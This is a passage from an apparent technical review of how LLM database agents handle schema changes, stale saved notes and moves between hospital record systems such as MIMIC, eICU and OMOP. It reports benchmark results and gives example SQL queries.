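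If a table that the question needs is missing, the agent should say that it can't answer. Another version of Code Llama, trained on examples of this kind, correctly refused about 84% of the time. It also wrongly refused almost 8% of the answerable questions on the original schemas. A hospital that moves old records to an archive would face the same trade-off between invented answers and needless refusals.

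### EHR-INSPECTOR on MIMIC-IV

*Towards Error-Free EHRs* includes a test that involves real added tables. EHR-INSPECTOR, the agent that checks clinical notes against a hospital's tables, was developed on MIMIC-III. Its designers ran it on MIMIC-IV, where the tables it could search included `emar` and `emar_detail`. They annotated seven discharge summaries for the purpose and compared the scores with those for the same type of note in MIMIC-III:

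| Lenient score | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75.59 | 68.18 |
| Precision | 66.99 | 69.18 |
| F1 | 71.03 | 68.67 |

Recall fell but precision did not, as on the renamed copy of MIMIC-III. Dividing recall by precision, as before, suggests that EHR-INSPECTOR selected about 13% fewer items for each item the annotators marked.

This pattern doesn't suggest that the extra tables were the cause. EHR-INSPECTOR would presumably have looked up some drugs in the wrong table and reached wrong verdicts if `emar` had confused it, lowering precision. Instead, precision rose by two points.

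The notes are a more likely cause. MIMIC-III shifts the dates in its notes, but MIMIC-IV removes the dates. EHR-INSPECTOR uses them to decide which items belong to the current stay, so without them it may drop items it should check. The study doesn't test this explanation.

MIMIC-IV also drops one of the two tables for fluid intake and renames the other. Its diagnosis tables contain codes from two editions of the International Classification of Diseases instead of one, according to MIMIC. The comparison therefore combines added, removed and renamed tables with new codes and new notes.

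Seven notes is also a very small sample. The researchers average their scores over notes, so one unusually difficult note, with recall 52 points below the rest, would lower the average by the 7.4 points observed. The MIMIC-III figures come from the best of three runs, and the loss of recall is 5.5 points when measured against the average of all the scorings. The test gives some reassurance that EHR-INSPECTOR still works on a newer version of the database, but it can't show how much two extra tables reduce its performance.

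### Narrowing a large schema

One way to handle irrelevant tables is to remove them before writing the query. Zhang and colleagues tried this with parts of CHESS, a text-to-SQL system. GPT-4o deleted the tables and columns it considered irrelevant, and the version of Code Llama trained only on original schemas then wrote the query. On the questions with added tables, the share of answers that human graders accepted rose from 46% to 57%. The share did not rise on merged tables, because GPT-4o sometimes deleted columns that the query needed.

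Since a missing column is worse than an unnecessary one, *AutoLink* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small part of the schema and lets an agent add to it. The agent never sees the full schema. It begins with the question, the names of all the tables, and the columns whose names and descriptions are closest in meaning to the question (30 columns for BIRD and 100 for Spider 2.0-Lite).

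The agent then has up to ten turns to look for missing columns. It can query the database for column names or sample values, or describe a missing column in words and get the three closest matches. It can also draft and run a full query, since an error or an empty result may show that a column is still missing. The agent adds useful columns along the way and stops when it considers the set complete. A separate step then writes the final query.

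In the published example, a user wants the phone numbers of directly funded charter schools that opened after 1 January 2000. The initial columns include the phone number but not the opening date. The agent searches the `schools` table for column names that begin with "open", finds the opening date column and adds it. It then asks for a column about charter funding, adds that, and runs a draft query to check that nothing else is missing.

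Wang and colleagues measure success with strict recall, the share of questions for which the selected columns include every column in the gold query. If the gold query uses five columns, selecting only four of them counts as a failure.

| | BIRD development set | Spider 2.0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Average columns per database | about 80 | over 800 |
| Average columns AutoLink kept | 35.8 | 159.4 |
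| Strict recall | 97.4% | 91.2% |
| Best execution accuracy | 68.7% | 34.9% |

On Spider 2.0-Lite, the next best method reached a strict recall of 64.0%. It kept only 49 columns on average, so part of AutoLink's lead comes from keeping more. But a simple similarity search that kept about as many columns as AutoLink reached only 43.6%, so the exploration also helped. AutoLink's lead was largest on databases with more than 3,000 columns, where its recall stayed near 90% and every other method's fell below 40%.

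The search for a described column was the most useful tool. Without it, recall on Spider 2.0-Lite fell from 91.2% to 84.5%. Removing direct exploration of the database lowered recall to 88.8%, and removing the draft queries lowered it to 89.6%. The search compares the agent's description with column names and any available documentation, so it would probably work much worse on undocumented columns with opaque names, though the study doesn't test this.

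Finding the columns is also only part of the task. The gap between recall and execution accuracy implies that AutoLink answered more than half of the Spider 2.0-Lite questions wrongly despite having every necessary column. *AgentSM* (2026) reports a similar result for the text-to-SQL agent it introduces. When that agent received the correct tables and columns for a set of Spider 2.0-Lite questions, its accuracy rose substantially, but only to 55.3%.

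Strict recall does not penalize extra columns. If a user asks which patients received vancomycin, AutoLink may well keep both `prescriptions` and `emar`, since both match the question. It would then get a perfect score for schema linking, although the hard decision of which table to use would remain. Narrowing the schema removes tables about unrelated subjects but does little to separate two tables about the same subject.

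### Distractor tables for agents

A direct test would ask a tool-using agent the same questions before and after adding misleading tables. Few such results have been published. *EvoSchema* still provides the clearest measurement of the effect of added tables alone, but its figures come from models without tools.

*An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) contains the closest test from that year. It modifies BIRD's databases to resemble the clutter that large organisations accumulate. It splits some tables by region or period and copies others into production, staging and testing versions. Some staging copies contain an extra 10% of duplicated rows, and others have missing values. Further copies have broken links or contain only a fifth of the original rows.

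These distractors are harder to spot than the unrelated tables in *EvoSchema*, because a copy can have the same columns as the original. A query that counts rows will run on any copy, but it returns a number 10% too high on a staging copy with duplicated rows and a fifth of the true number on a one-fifth sample. The copies have labels, such as the suffix `_stg` and the description "Dirty STG version". Leftover copies in a hospital's database may have no such labels, and an agent would then have to compare the tables' contents or ask someone.

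*TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis by language models, adds misleading columns instead of tables. For example, it might put planned transport volume next to actual transport volume. Its rules for building these distractors would also suit tables. The wording of the question and the original table must rule out the false column, so only one answer is right. The false column must also differ from the true one in at least 30% of the records relevant to the answer, which makes it less likely that an agent will choose the false column and still get the right result.

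The vancomycin question would need changes to meet these rules. The word "received" suggests using `emar`, but for patients admitted before the hospital introduced barcode scanning, `prescriptions` may be the only one of the two tables with any record of the drug. Making the question fair would mean limiting it to patients admitted after scanning began and first checking that the two tables give different counts.

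## When the schema changes while the agent is in use

In most of the tests so far, the agent began each question with no record of earlier questions. An agent in daily use can save what it learns. If it takes six queries to find out that `t_8e107` holds hospital admissions, it can write that down and skip the search next time. SQLAgent's stored examples work this way, but they can become wrong when the database changes, like the outdated descriptions that misled QUVI.

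### What an agent saves

Saved schema knowledge is whatever an agent keeps from earlier work on a database, such as notes, old questions with queries that worked, or written procedures, which developers call skills. It is stored outside the model, in files or in the prompt, so it can cover a private database that no model has seen in training. Staff can also read, date, correct or delete it, which they can't do with a schema the model has memorised.

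The two kinds of memory also fail differently. A model that writes MIMIC's `subject_id` in a query at another hospital is using a column name from a different database. A saved note describes the database being queried but may be out of date, and the agent has good reason to trust it because it worked last week.

Saved notes can help a great deal. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 forty questions about an unfamiliar database. With notes, it answered 70% correctly, compared with 39% without them, and ran 5.6 queries per question instead of 8.8, even though the database changed halfway through.

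### Forty questions about a product database

Those questions come from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to measure whether AI systems improve with experience. One of its six tasks uses a SQLite database of Amazon products and reviews, with 50,000 products each from office products, electronics and musical instruments. The agent doesn't receive the schema. Column names are abbreviated, so price is `prc` and timestamp is `ts`, and the three product groups follow different conventions. Electronics has no attributes table, for example, and musical instruments has no taxonomy table. The database also contains decoys, such as an old 30-day average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

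The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If it runs $q$ queries, its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - q/15 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The maximum total is 40, but even an agent that has memorized the schema usually needs one query to get a number, so the practical limit is about 37.

After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. They make four changes:

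| Change | What happens to saved knowledge |
|---|---|
| The attributes table for musical instruments loses rows and gains the suffix `_legacy`, and a new table replaces it | A query with the old name returns an error; one that switches to the `_legacy` table runs on incomplete data |
| Musical instrument reviews get separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old timestamps become blank | A query that filters on the old timestamp runs but misses reviews |
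| Electronics gets a second price column, `prc_v2`, with updated prices | A query on the old column runs and returns old prices |
| Office product reviews get a new column for verified purchases, filled in for only 70% of rows | A query that switches to the new column misses reviews |

Only the renamed table produces an error message. The last change also shows that an agent can't simply prefer whatever is newest.

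Accounts differ on whether the agent is told about the migration. Suresh and colleagues call it unannounced. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, who leads the project, says that the model receives a notice. Either way, the agent gets feedback after a wrong answer. In Suresh and colleagues' runs, this feedback included the correct number, which is help that a hospital's agent would rarely have.

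The scoring makes it worthwhile to check old notes. Suppose a note lets the agent answer with one query, for a reward of 14/15, and checking the note first takes one more query. If $p$ is the chance that the note is stale and would spoil the answer, and the check always reveals the right column, then checking pays when

$$\frac{13}{15} > (1-p)\,\frac{14}{15}, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \frac{1}{14} \approx 7\%$$

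In a hospital, where a wrong answer costs far more than an extra query, the threshold would be lower still.

### A renamed price and a price in cents

The benchmark's price columns show why a change of unit is more dangerous than a change of name. `prc` holds dollars for office products and musical instruments but whole cents for electronics, so a $40 keyboard appears as 4000. Suppose an agent has counted the office products that cost more than $50 and saved its query:

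```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM items_g1 WHERE prc > 50;
```

If it reuses the query for electronics and changes only the table name, it will count every product above 50 cents.

The same thing can happen over time within one table. Imagine that the office products table holds just three products, priced at $12.50, $40 and $90, and that its maintainers make one of these changes:

| Change | Values in `prc` | Saved query returns | Correct answer |
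|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.50, 40.00, 90.00 | 1 | 1 |
| `prc` becomes `list_price` | column no longer exists | `no such column: prc` | 1 |
| Dollars become cents | 1250, 4000, 9000 | 3 | 1 |
| `prc_v2` arrives, with the $40 product now at $55 | 12.50, 40.00, 90.00 | 1 | 2 |

The agent has to look up the renamed column. The change to cents makes its answer wrong without triggering an error message, and the answer, 3, looks plausible. An average would be easier to catch because it would be a hundred times too high.

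Changes of format can be just as easy to miss. The benchmark's review tables record time in milliseconds, in seconds or as written-out dates. If an agent compares a cutoff in seconds with timestamps in milliseconds, every recent review passes the filter. A hospital laboratory might switch its glucose results from mg/dL to mmol/L, which makes the numbers about 18 times smaller. A saved search for results above 126 would then find almost no patients.

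### Which memory methods did best

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a memory method. The simplest method keeps the whole history in the prompt. Another gives the model a notepad in which it keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts notes automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each question. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, continue one long conversation and condense it as it grows. The researchers also ran each combination with its memory wiped between questions, and they measured the gain from experience as the difference between the two scores.

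| Memory | Model | Total reward (of 40) | With memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 17.2 | 4.3 |
| Whole history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.7 | 6.1 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0 | 3.5 |
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.6 | 4.7 |
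| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

Every system did better with its memory than without, but even the best earned little more than half the possible reward. The totals are averages of five runs, except Codex's, which comes from one run. In late November 2026 the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only these twelve systems, so it had no results for newer models.

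Across all six tasks, Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. On the database task, all three models did worse with a notepad than with the whole history, but GPT-5.4 did better with Mem0. That 3.4-point lead could be chance, since the standard errors are 1.3 and 1.7.

The researchers describe a common failure in which a system holds on to an early mistake despite feedback that its answers are wrong. Asawa suggests in the talk that a model may be too confident in notes it has already written, which makes them harder to revise, but offers this as intuition, not a finding. The totals don't show how often this failure occurred on this task, because they combine questions from before and after the migration.

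### Before and after the migration

Suresh and colleagues report the average reward at question 20 and again at question 40, so the average for questions 21 to 40 can be calculated separately. They tested two ways of keeping notes with GPT-5.4. In both, a second agent, the curator, reads the record of each finished question and updates the notes. In one version the curator has only that record and the feedback, while in the other it can also run read-only queries to check a note before saving it.

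| Curator | Questions 1–20 | Questions 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Works from the record alone | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Can also query the database | 0.541 | 0.589 |

Neither score fell after the migration, but the migration may still have done harm, because the agent started the first half with no notes and the second half has different questions. A run of the same forty questions on an unchanged database would show any harm. The researchers did run a version without a migration, but it used thirty questions and different models.

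They suggest that the checking curator stayed ahead after the migration because it refreshed stale notes, but it was already 0.055 ahead before the migration, and its lead grew by only 0.02 afterwards. Checking also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average by 0.075 on the database that never changed, so checks seem to improve notes in general, with little sign of a special benefit after a migration. Even the overall difference is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the two totals overlap (20.0 ± 6.5 and 22.6 ± 2.1).

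The published notes show what the checks can do in individual cases. In one note, the curator without database access still told the agent to look up instrument brands in `attrs_g3`, a table that no longer existed. The other curator named its replacement, `product_attributes_g3`. Another unchecked note, on the price of electronics, recorded feedback that averaging the column `prc_usd` silently gives the wrong answer, about 52.96 instead of 96.23, but did not explain why or how to get the correct answer.

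### How many saved notes do harm

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured the harm from individual notes on the same database task. They froze each system's notes after question 30, ten questions into the migrated database, and split them into single claims. They removed one claim at a time and compared the agent's scores on the last ten questions with and without it, repeating each comparison five times. They counted a claim as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for its effect was entirely below zero.

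With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, 11.7% of Mem0's claims and 20.2% of ACE's were harmful. The figures were higher for two systems that write skills, at 25.9% for SkillOpt and 32.7% for Trace2Skill. These systems still contained misleading claims after feedback from ten questions on the new schema.

Not all of these claims were stale. Some depended on information the agent wouldn't have next time, and others didn't suit the later questions. The rates were also similar on two of the benchmark's other tasks, which involve medical studies and bug fixes, so the database migration may not be the main cause. But the test can miss stale claims that come in pairs. If two notes name the same obsolete column, removing one changes little.

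Huang and Ma's own system, RIKA, attaches a schema version to what it saves. In their worked example, an agent inspects a database and records that "in schema version 1" order amounts are in `orders.amount`. After a migration, it adds that version 2 keeps them in `orders.value`. The old fact remains true of version 1, so the two don't conflict. RIKA saves such direct observations at once but withholds a generalisation from the agent until its evidence count reaches three. Each supporting observation adds one to the count, and each contrary one subtracts one. In the example, an agent might conclude from version 1 that every version labels finished orders `completed`. The claim's count rises to two, then drops to one when version 2 turns out to use `settled`.

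Only 3.7% of RIKA's claims were harmful, close to the 2.5% that this test would flag by chance if no claim had any effect. When RIKA saved every claim immediately, the share of harmful claims rose to 22.1% and the average reward fell from 0.281 to 0.225.

However, cleaner notes gave RIKA little advantage over other methods. It beat the next best method by 0.007 to 0.024 per question with three models, but with GPT-5.4 it scored 0.351, below Mem0's 0.431. Agents may be able to work around many bad notes, or RIKA's cautious approach may also hold back some useful ones.

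### Detecting stale skills before the agent uses them

An institution could check an agent's saved procedures whenever something changes, instead of waiting for wrong answers. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftBench to test such checks. DriftBench is a software engineering benchmark, not a database one. It starts from 49 skills that rely on web addresses, program versions, settings and data fields, and tests whether a monitor can detect the changes that break a skill without raising false alarms about other changes.

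DriftBench has 880 pairs. In 281 of them, a change breaks something the skill needs. A language model generated 174 of these changes, and the other 107 really happened. The other 599 pairs are controls in which the skill still works. Of these, 49 have no change and 300 change only the formatting. The remaining 250 are harder because they change a value the skill doesn't depend on. For example, a new version number matters if the skill installs that version, but not if the number appears only in a comment.

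The researchers' monitor, SkillGuard, uses a language model to decide which details a skill depends on, then checks whether those details have changed. It raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, while a simpler check that tested every address and version it found had a false alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard caught 76% of the harmful changes with the best of five models and 24% with the worst. The 76% matches 32 of the 42 changes in the study's breakdown by type, so it seems to be based on a small part of the benchmark.

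In that test, SkillGuard received a list of what had changed. The researchers also ran it without a list on 49 real skills, 22 of which had been labeled out of date in advance. It flagged 12 of those 22, plus two others that reviewers later decided were also out of date.

SkillGuard caught schema changes less often than any other type of change. It detected three of five and repaired two, while it detected all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but Fan and colleagues' explanation would apply to databases too. Skills often mention data fields only in running text or sample output, where a monitor can easily overlook them, and several fields may have to change together.

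Without a list of changes, SkillGuard relies on public sources such as software registries, which contain nothing about a hospital's private schema. The hospital's database team would have to supply the list or let the monitor read the current table and column names. Either would let SkillGuard catch a renamed column, but not a price that had changed from dollars to cents, because it compares the text of a skill with the old value of whatever changed, and the saved query `WHERE prc > 50` never mentions dollars. If the agent had also saved the unit and a typical value, such as "`prc` is in dollars, mostly under 200", a monitor could compare the note with the stored prices and detect the mismatch.

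## Moving an agent to another hospital's database

An agent moved to another hospital's database encounters new names, different tables and unfamiliar ways of recording data all at once. A renamed copy of MIMIC reproduces only the new names, because it still contains one Boston hospital's data, organized the same way.

### What differs besides the names

*EMR-AGENT* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows how three public intensive care databases store heart rate. In MIMIC-III, each reading is a row marked with the item number 211. In eICU, heart rate has its own column, `heartrate`. SICdb, a database from Salzburg, Austria, uses the label `HeartRateECG`. An agent can't turn a MIMIC-III query into an eICU query just by swapping names, because the MIMIC-III query filters rows by item number and the eICU query selects a column.

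Codes rarely match one to one either. For a list of 56 vital signs and laboratory tests, clinical experts found 126 codes in MIMIC-III, 53 in eICU and 87 in SICdb. If a hospital has three codes for the same test and the agent finds only one, the agent's count will probably be too low.

Times and units also vary. eICU records times as minutes from admission to intensive care, while MIMIC records dates. Moving an agent between countries can cause the same error as a laboratory changing its glucose units. For example, many European hospitals report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in µmol/L instead of mg/dL, which makes the number about 88 times larger.

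Some hospitals put several facts in one piece of text where others use separate columns. Lee and colleagues chose eICU and MIMIC-IV for EHR-ChatQA partly because of such differences, which include eICU's single-string prescriptions and MIMIC-IV's separate columns for drug, dose and unit. Suppose a user asks how many patients had a prescription for 5 mg of warfarin. On MIMIC-IV, an agent can test each fact separately:

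```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) FROM prescriptions
WHERE lower(drug) = 'warfarin'
  AND dose_val_rx = '5' AND dose_unit_rx = 'mg';
```

On eICU, it has to search within the text:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT p.uniquepid)
FROM medication AS m
JOIN patient AS p ON p.patientunitstayid = m.patientunitstayid
WHERE lower(m.drugname) LIKE '%warfarin%5 mg%';
```

This query also counts patients on 2.5 mg and 7.5 mg tablets, because both strengths end in "5 mg". Adding a space before the 5 excludes them, but the query then misses any entry that has no space there. The text may also give the tablet strength rather than the dose, so the query would count a patient who takes two 5 mg tablets as taking 5 mg.

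Hospitals and health services also build up their own definitions. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for the National Health Service (NHS) in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire, where analysts have defined 16,452 concepts for their own use. A search for "diabetes" returns 407 of them. For the drug semaglutide, one concept covers the last 3 months, another the last 12, and a third is called "Semaglutide Eligible". An agent asked for "patients on semaglutide" has to choose among them, and it can't tell from medical knowledge alone which one local staff normally use.

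### EMR-AGENT on three intensive care databases

EMR-AGENT prepares hospital data for research. It selects a cohort (the intensive care stays that meet a researcher's criteria) and extracts features (chosen facts about those stays). It starts with the list of tables and columns, ten sample values per column, the database's manual, and a short memo from clinical experts. It uses these to write a guide to the relevant columns, in which it also records what is still unclear.

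It then runs exploratory queries to fill the gaps. In the published example, a researcher wants only male patients, and the agent discovers that the database records "male" as the code 23. The agent then writes the full query. If the query fails or returns nothing, the agent goes back to the schema and tries again, up to five times. These retries catch many wrong names and codes, but not a query that returns the wrong group of patients.

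A separate agent finds the codes for vital signs and laboratory tests. It first looks for a column with a matching name. If it finds none, it lists the names, codes and units stored in the database, scores each entry from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the request, and keeps the best.

Lee, Hong and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They made seven cohort requests, such as men aged 19 to 29 with a recorded discharge time, and ran each ten times on every database. They also compared the agent's code mappings with those of two doctors, two nurses and another clinical expert.

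| | MIMIC-III | eICU | SICdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tables | 26 | 31 | 7 |
| Researchers' label | seen | seen | unseen |
| Cohort F1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy of extracted features | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Code mapping F1 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Cohort F1, no manual or memo | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Code mapping F1, no manual or memo | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The agent selected cohorts fairly well on all three databases, but three of the seven requests involved laboratory tests, and the researchers supplied the correct codes for those. The code mapping scores are much lower, so an agent that also had to find the codes itself would probably often select the wrong patients.

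The system was the same on each database, but it had help from people who knew the data. The eICU memo, for example, includes instructions to take laboratory results only from the `lab` table and to convert minutes to hours. Each memo also records the rules the experts followed when they built the answer key, so it may have raised the scores more than an ordinary manual would. Without the manual and memo, the code mapping score on SICdb fell from 0.54 to 0.14.

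The MIMIC-III memo has three notes on selecting cohorts and the eICU memo has five, but the SICdb memo has none. This may partly explain SICdb's lower cohort score, though SICdb also scored lowest when the agent had no documents.

### Was SICdb really unseen?

Lee, Hong and colleagues call SICdb unseen because the version they used came out in September 2024, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended in June 2024. But their reference list dates SICdb to 2023, so an earlier version was probably public before the cutoff, and the model could have learned its table names from documentation or code.

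SICdb was still probably much less familiar to the models than MIMIC-III, which researchers had been writing about for eight years. It is better described as "little known" than "unseen". Newer models have had more chances to learn it, since *EMR-AGENT* prints some of SICdb's table names, such as `data_float_h`.

Whether the model had read about a database doesn't explain the scores well. In one test, the researchers removed the documents, the exploratory queries and the error correction, leaving the agent with little more than the schema and sample values. Cohort F1 was 0.44 on MIMIC-III, 0.43 on SICdb and 0 on eICU, although eICU had been public for years. The likely reason for the zero is that eICU stores ages as text, which seems to have mattered more on this test than the model's familiarity with the database. All seven requests set an age limit, and a query that compares text with a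 number can fail outright.

### AgentEHR's move from MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-III

*AGENTEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents predict what happens next in a patient's care. The agent receives a patient's number and a point in time, explores the record with at least 19 tools, and lists the likely diagnoses, laboratory tests, microbiology tests, prescriptions, procedures or transfers. The list is scored by F1 against what the hospital recorded.

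The benchmark has three parts. One covers common conditions in MIMIC-IV and another covers rare ones. The third uses MIMIC-III, which the researchers call a "systemic shift" because its tables and the amount of information in them differ from MIMIC-IV's. They compared all three parts using only one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table gives average F1 over the six tasks:

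| Method | MIMIC-IV, common | MIMIC-IV, rare | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| ReSum | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.120 |
| RetroSum | 0.196 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| RetroSum with stored lessons | 0.212 | 0.161 | 0.155 |

ReAct is the ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls. ReSum replaces the history of a long task with a summary as it goes. RetroSum, the researchers' own method, keeps the history and regularly re-summarises all of it, so it can pick up details that seemed unimportant earlier. The last version also retrieves lessons from similar past cases.

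Every method did worse on MIMIC-III than on common conditions in MIMIC-IV, but unfamiliar tables may not be the reason. With ReAct, F1 for procedures fell from 0.247 to 0.012 and F1 for diagnoses from 0.096 to 0.040, while the other four tasks improved. An agent that had trouble navigating the new tables would probably have lost accuracy on more tasks. The answers may have changed instead, since the two databases don't use the same sets of medical codes. The MIMIC-III part also isn't limited to common conditions, and ReAct's performance fell slightly more when it moved from common to rare conditions within MIMIC-IV than when it moved to MIMIC-III.

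The two databases also come from the same hospital and cover overlapping years, so AgentEHR tests a change of database version more than a change of institution. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that data from a single medical centre may not reflect how other hospitals work, and they leave multi-centre tests to future research. Both databases are public, so a model may have memorised both schemas.

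### One schema for every hospital

Hospitals can also convert their data to a shared schema, so that the agent doesn't have to learn a new one at each hospital. The most widely used is the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model. *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks using it cover nearly one billion patients in 83 countries.

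OMOP standardises the tables and the codes. Patients go in `person`, visits in `visit_occurrence`, diagnoses in `condition_occurrence` and drugs in `drug_exposure`. Each diagnosis, drug or test gets a standard concept number, based on vocabularies such as SNOMED CT for conditions, RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests. The `concept_ancestor` table links each concept to the broader ones above it, so a query for a drug can include all of its brands and strengths.

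OMOP's table names are public and the same at every hospital that uses it, so a model that has memorised them can write correct names for a hospital it has never seen.

But staff at each hospital still have to decide where every record goes and which standard concept matches each local code. OMOP also keeps the hospital's original entries next to the standard ones, and an agent can use the wrong column. Qian, Giuffre and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNavigator*, illustrate their agent with an OMOP query that reads a patient's sex from `gender_source_value`, which holds whatever the hospital first recorded. For one patient this works well. For a count of female patients, an agent might write either of these:

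```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM person WHERE gender_source_value = 'F';

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM person WHERE gender_concept_id = 8532;
```

The upper query returns 0 at a hospital that writes "Female" in full. The lower query uses OMOP's number for female, so it works at any hospital where staff have mapped the entries correctly.

Conversion can also leave information out. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng et al., 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, points out that a common model doesn't guarantee that a hospital has mapped every source or detail a study needs. Hospitals still differ in how they link records, which records they hold and what a recorded event means. For example, one hospital might fill `drug_exposure` from drug orders and another from the doses nurses gave. The same query would then answer different questions at the two hospitals, much like the `prescriptions` and `emar` queries on MIMIC-IV.

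### FastOMOP on public and private data

FastOMOP divides the work among three agents. One plans, another matches the words of the question to OMOP concepts, and the third writes the SQL. Rules outside the agents block any query that would change the database or break the hospital's policies.

Moeller-Grell and colleagues tested it on three OMOP databases. One holds 27 artificial patients generated by a program called Synthea. Another is MIMIC-IV in OMOP form. The third, IDRIL, is private and covers more than two million patients at Lancashire Teaching Hospitals in England. The researchers wrote 56 question templates and filled them with drugs and conditions that each database contained. They adjusted the agents' prompts on one example of each template, then left the prompts unchanged.

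| Type of question | Synthea | MIMIC-IV | Lancashire |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| One drug | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Two or more drugs, all required | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Order or timing of events | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| All questions | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Number of questions | 680 | 1,101 | 266 |

The scores are the share of answerable questions that the agents got right. They were slightly higher on the private Lancashire database than on MIMIC-IV, and the mix of questions doesn't explain the difference. With Lancashire's mix, the MIMIC-IV score would rise only from 0.84 to 0.85. The test gives no sign that the agents depended on having seen a database before, as one would hope when every site uses the same schema.

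Single-drug questions are an exception. The agents answered 15 of 30 (50%) correctly in Lancashire and 120 of 150 (80%) on MIMIC-IV. Difficulty mapping British drug records to RxNorm could explain the gap, but the agents did better in Lancashire on questions about several drugs, and the study doesn't analyse the difference.

These questions can't reveal a faulty conversion, because the researchers built the gold queries from the concepts already in each database. If Lancashire's staff had mapped a drug to the wrong concept, the gold query and the agent's query would miss the same patients, and the answer would count as correct. The scores measure only how well the agents query the converted data.

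The questions are also precise. For example, "How many patients are taking dalteparin?" includes the drug's name, so the agents don't have to decide what the user means. Accuracy fell to 0.4 on questions with three or more concepts. The researchers attribute this partly to their crude text search for matching concepts.

### Local differences that OMOP leaves in place

A harder task gave much worse results on real hospital data. In *Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms*, Ye, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems to write SQL that finds patients with type 2 diabetes. The systems had to decide what counts as evidence of the disease. The researchers tested them on an artificial OMOP database and on OMOP data from University of North Carolina (UNC) Health, and compared their results with an established research definition.

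When the systems had little information about the database, none of their queries for UNC ran without changes, although both databases follow the same data model. With detailed descriptions of the tables and codes, every UNC query ran, but F1 was only 0.57 to 0.68, compared with 0.54 for a simple search by diagnosis code. The system that did best on the artificial data, with an F1 of 0.99, scored 0.64 at UNC.

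Part of that fall probably comes from the difference between artificial and real records, which would affect results at any hospital. Most errors at UNC were patients wrongly included. The best-informed queries found over 90% of the patients who met the definition but also returned many who didn't. A researcher who saw only a long list of patients would have no obvious reason to suspect that many didn't belong on it.

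Qian and colleagues developed EHRNavigator on questions about MIMIC-III, then tested it at Yale New Haven Hospital, where it had to query OMOP data instead. The agent needed no retraining because it reads the new schema and writes its own description of each table. It correctly answered 86 of 100 questions written by doctors about how a single patient's treatment or test results changed over time. With GPT-4o, the agent had scored 84% and 95% on two sets of MIMIC-III questions, but those questions were too different from the ones at Yale for the scores to show whether the move reduced accuracy.

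In eight of the 14 failures, the agent used the wrong hospital visit. For example, when asked for laboratory results from a patient's last visit, the agent sometimes reported results from an earlier visit if the last one had none. Asking for the last "inpatient visit" helped. What counts as a visit probably depends on how the hospital records outpatient appointments and other short contacts.

Another three failures came from facts that Yale's staff had written in free text, such as the instructions for a medicine. In another failure, the strength of a drug was part of its name, as in "20mg/ml", while the volume was in a separate column. This problem is much like the one with eICU's prescriptions, but it occurred in a database that already followed the common model. The last two failures came from too many old records and a misreading of correct evidence.

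### Writing down a site's habits for MIMIC-IV

VirtualTrialHarness gives the agent written skills for each site instead of relying on a common model. The system supports virtual trials, which compare treatments using existing hospital records instead of recruiting patients. The skills cover local practices, such as how to tell whether a drug was given or only ordered, and which number links a patient's records.

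Li and colleagues developed the system for the Mayo Clinic and then moved it to MIMIC-IV. They kept the general design but wrote five new skills, which explain how MIMIC-IV handles patient and stay identifiers, age at admission, event times, units and medication records. They also had to adapt the software that runs the queries.

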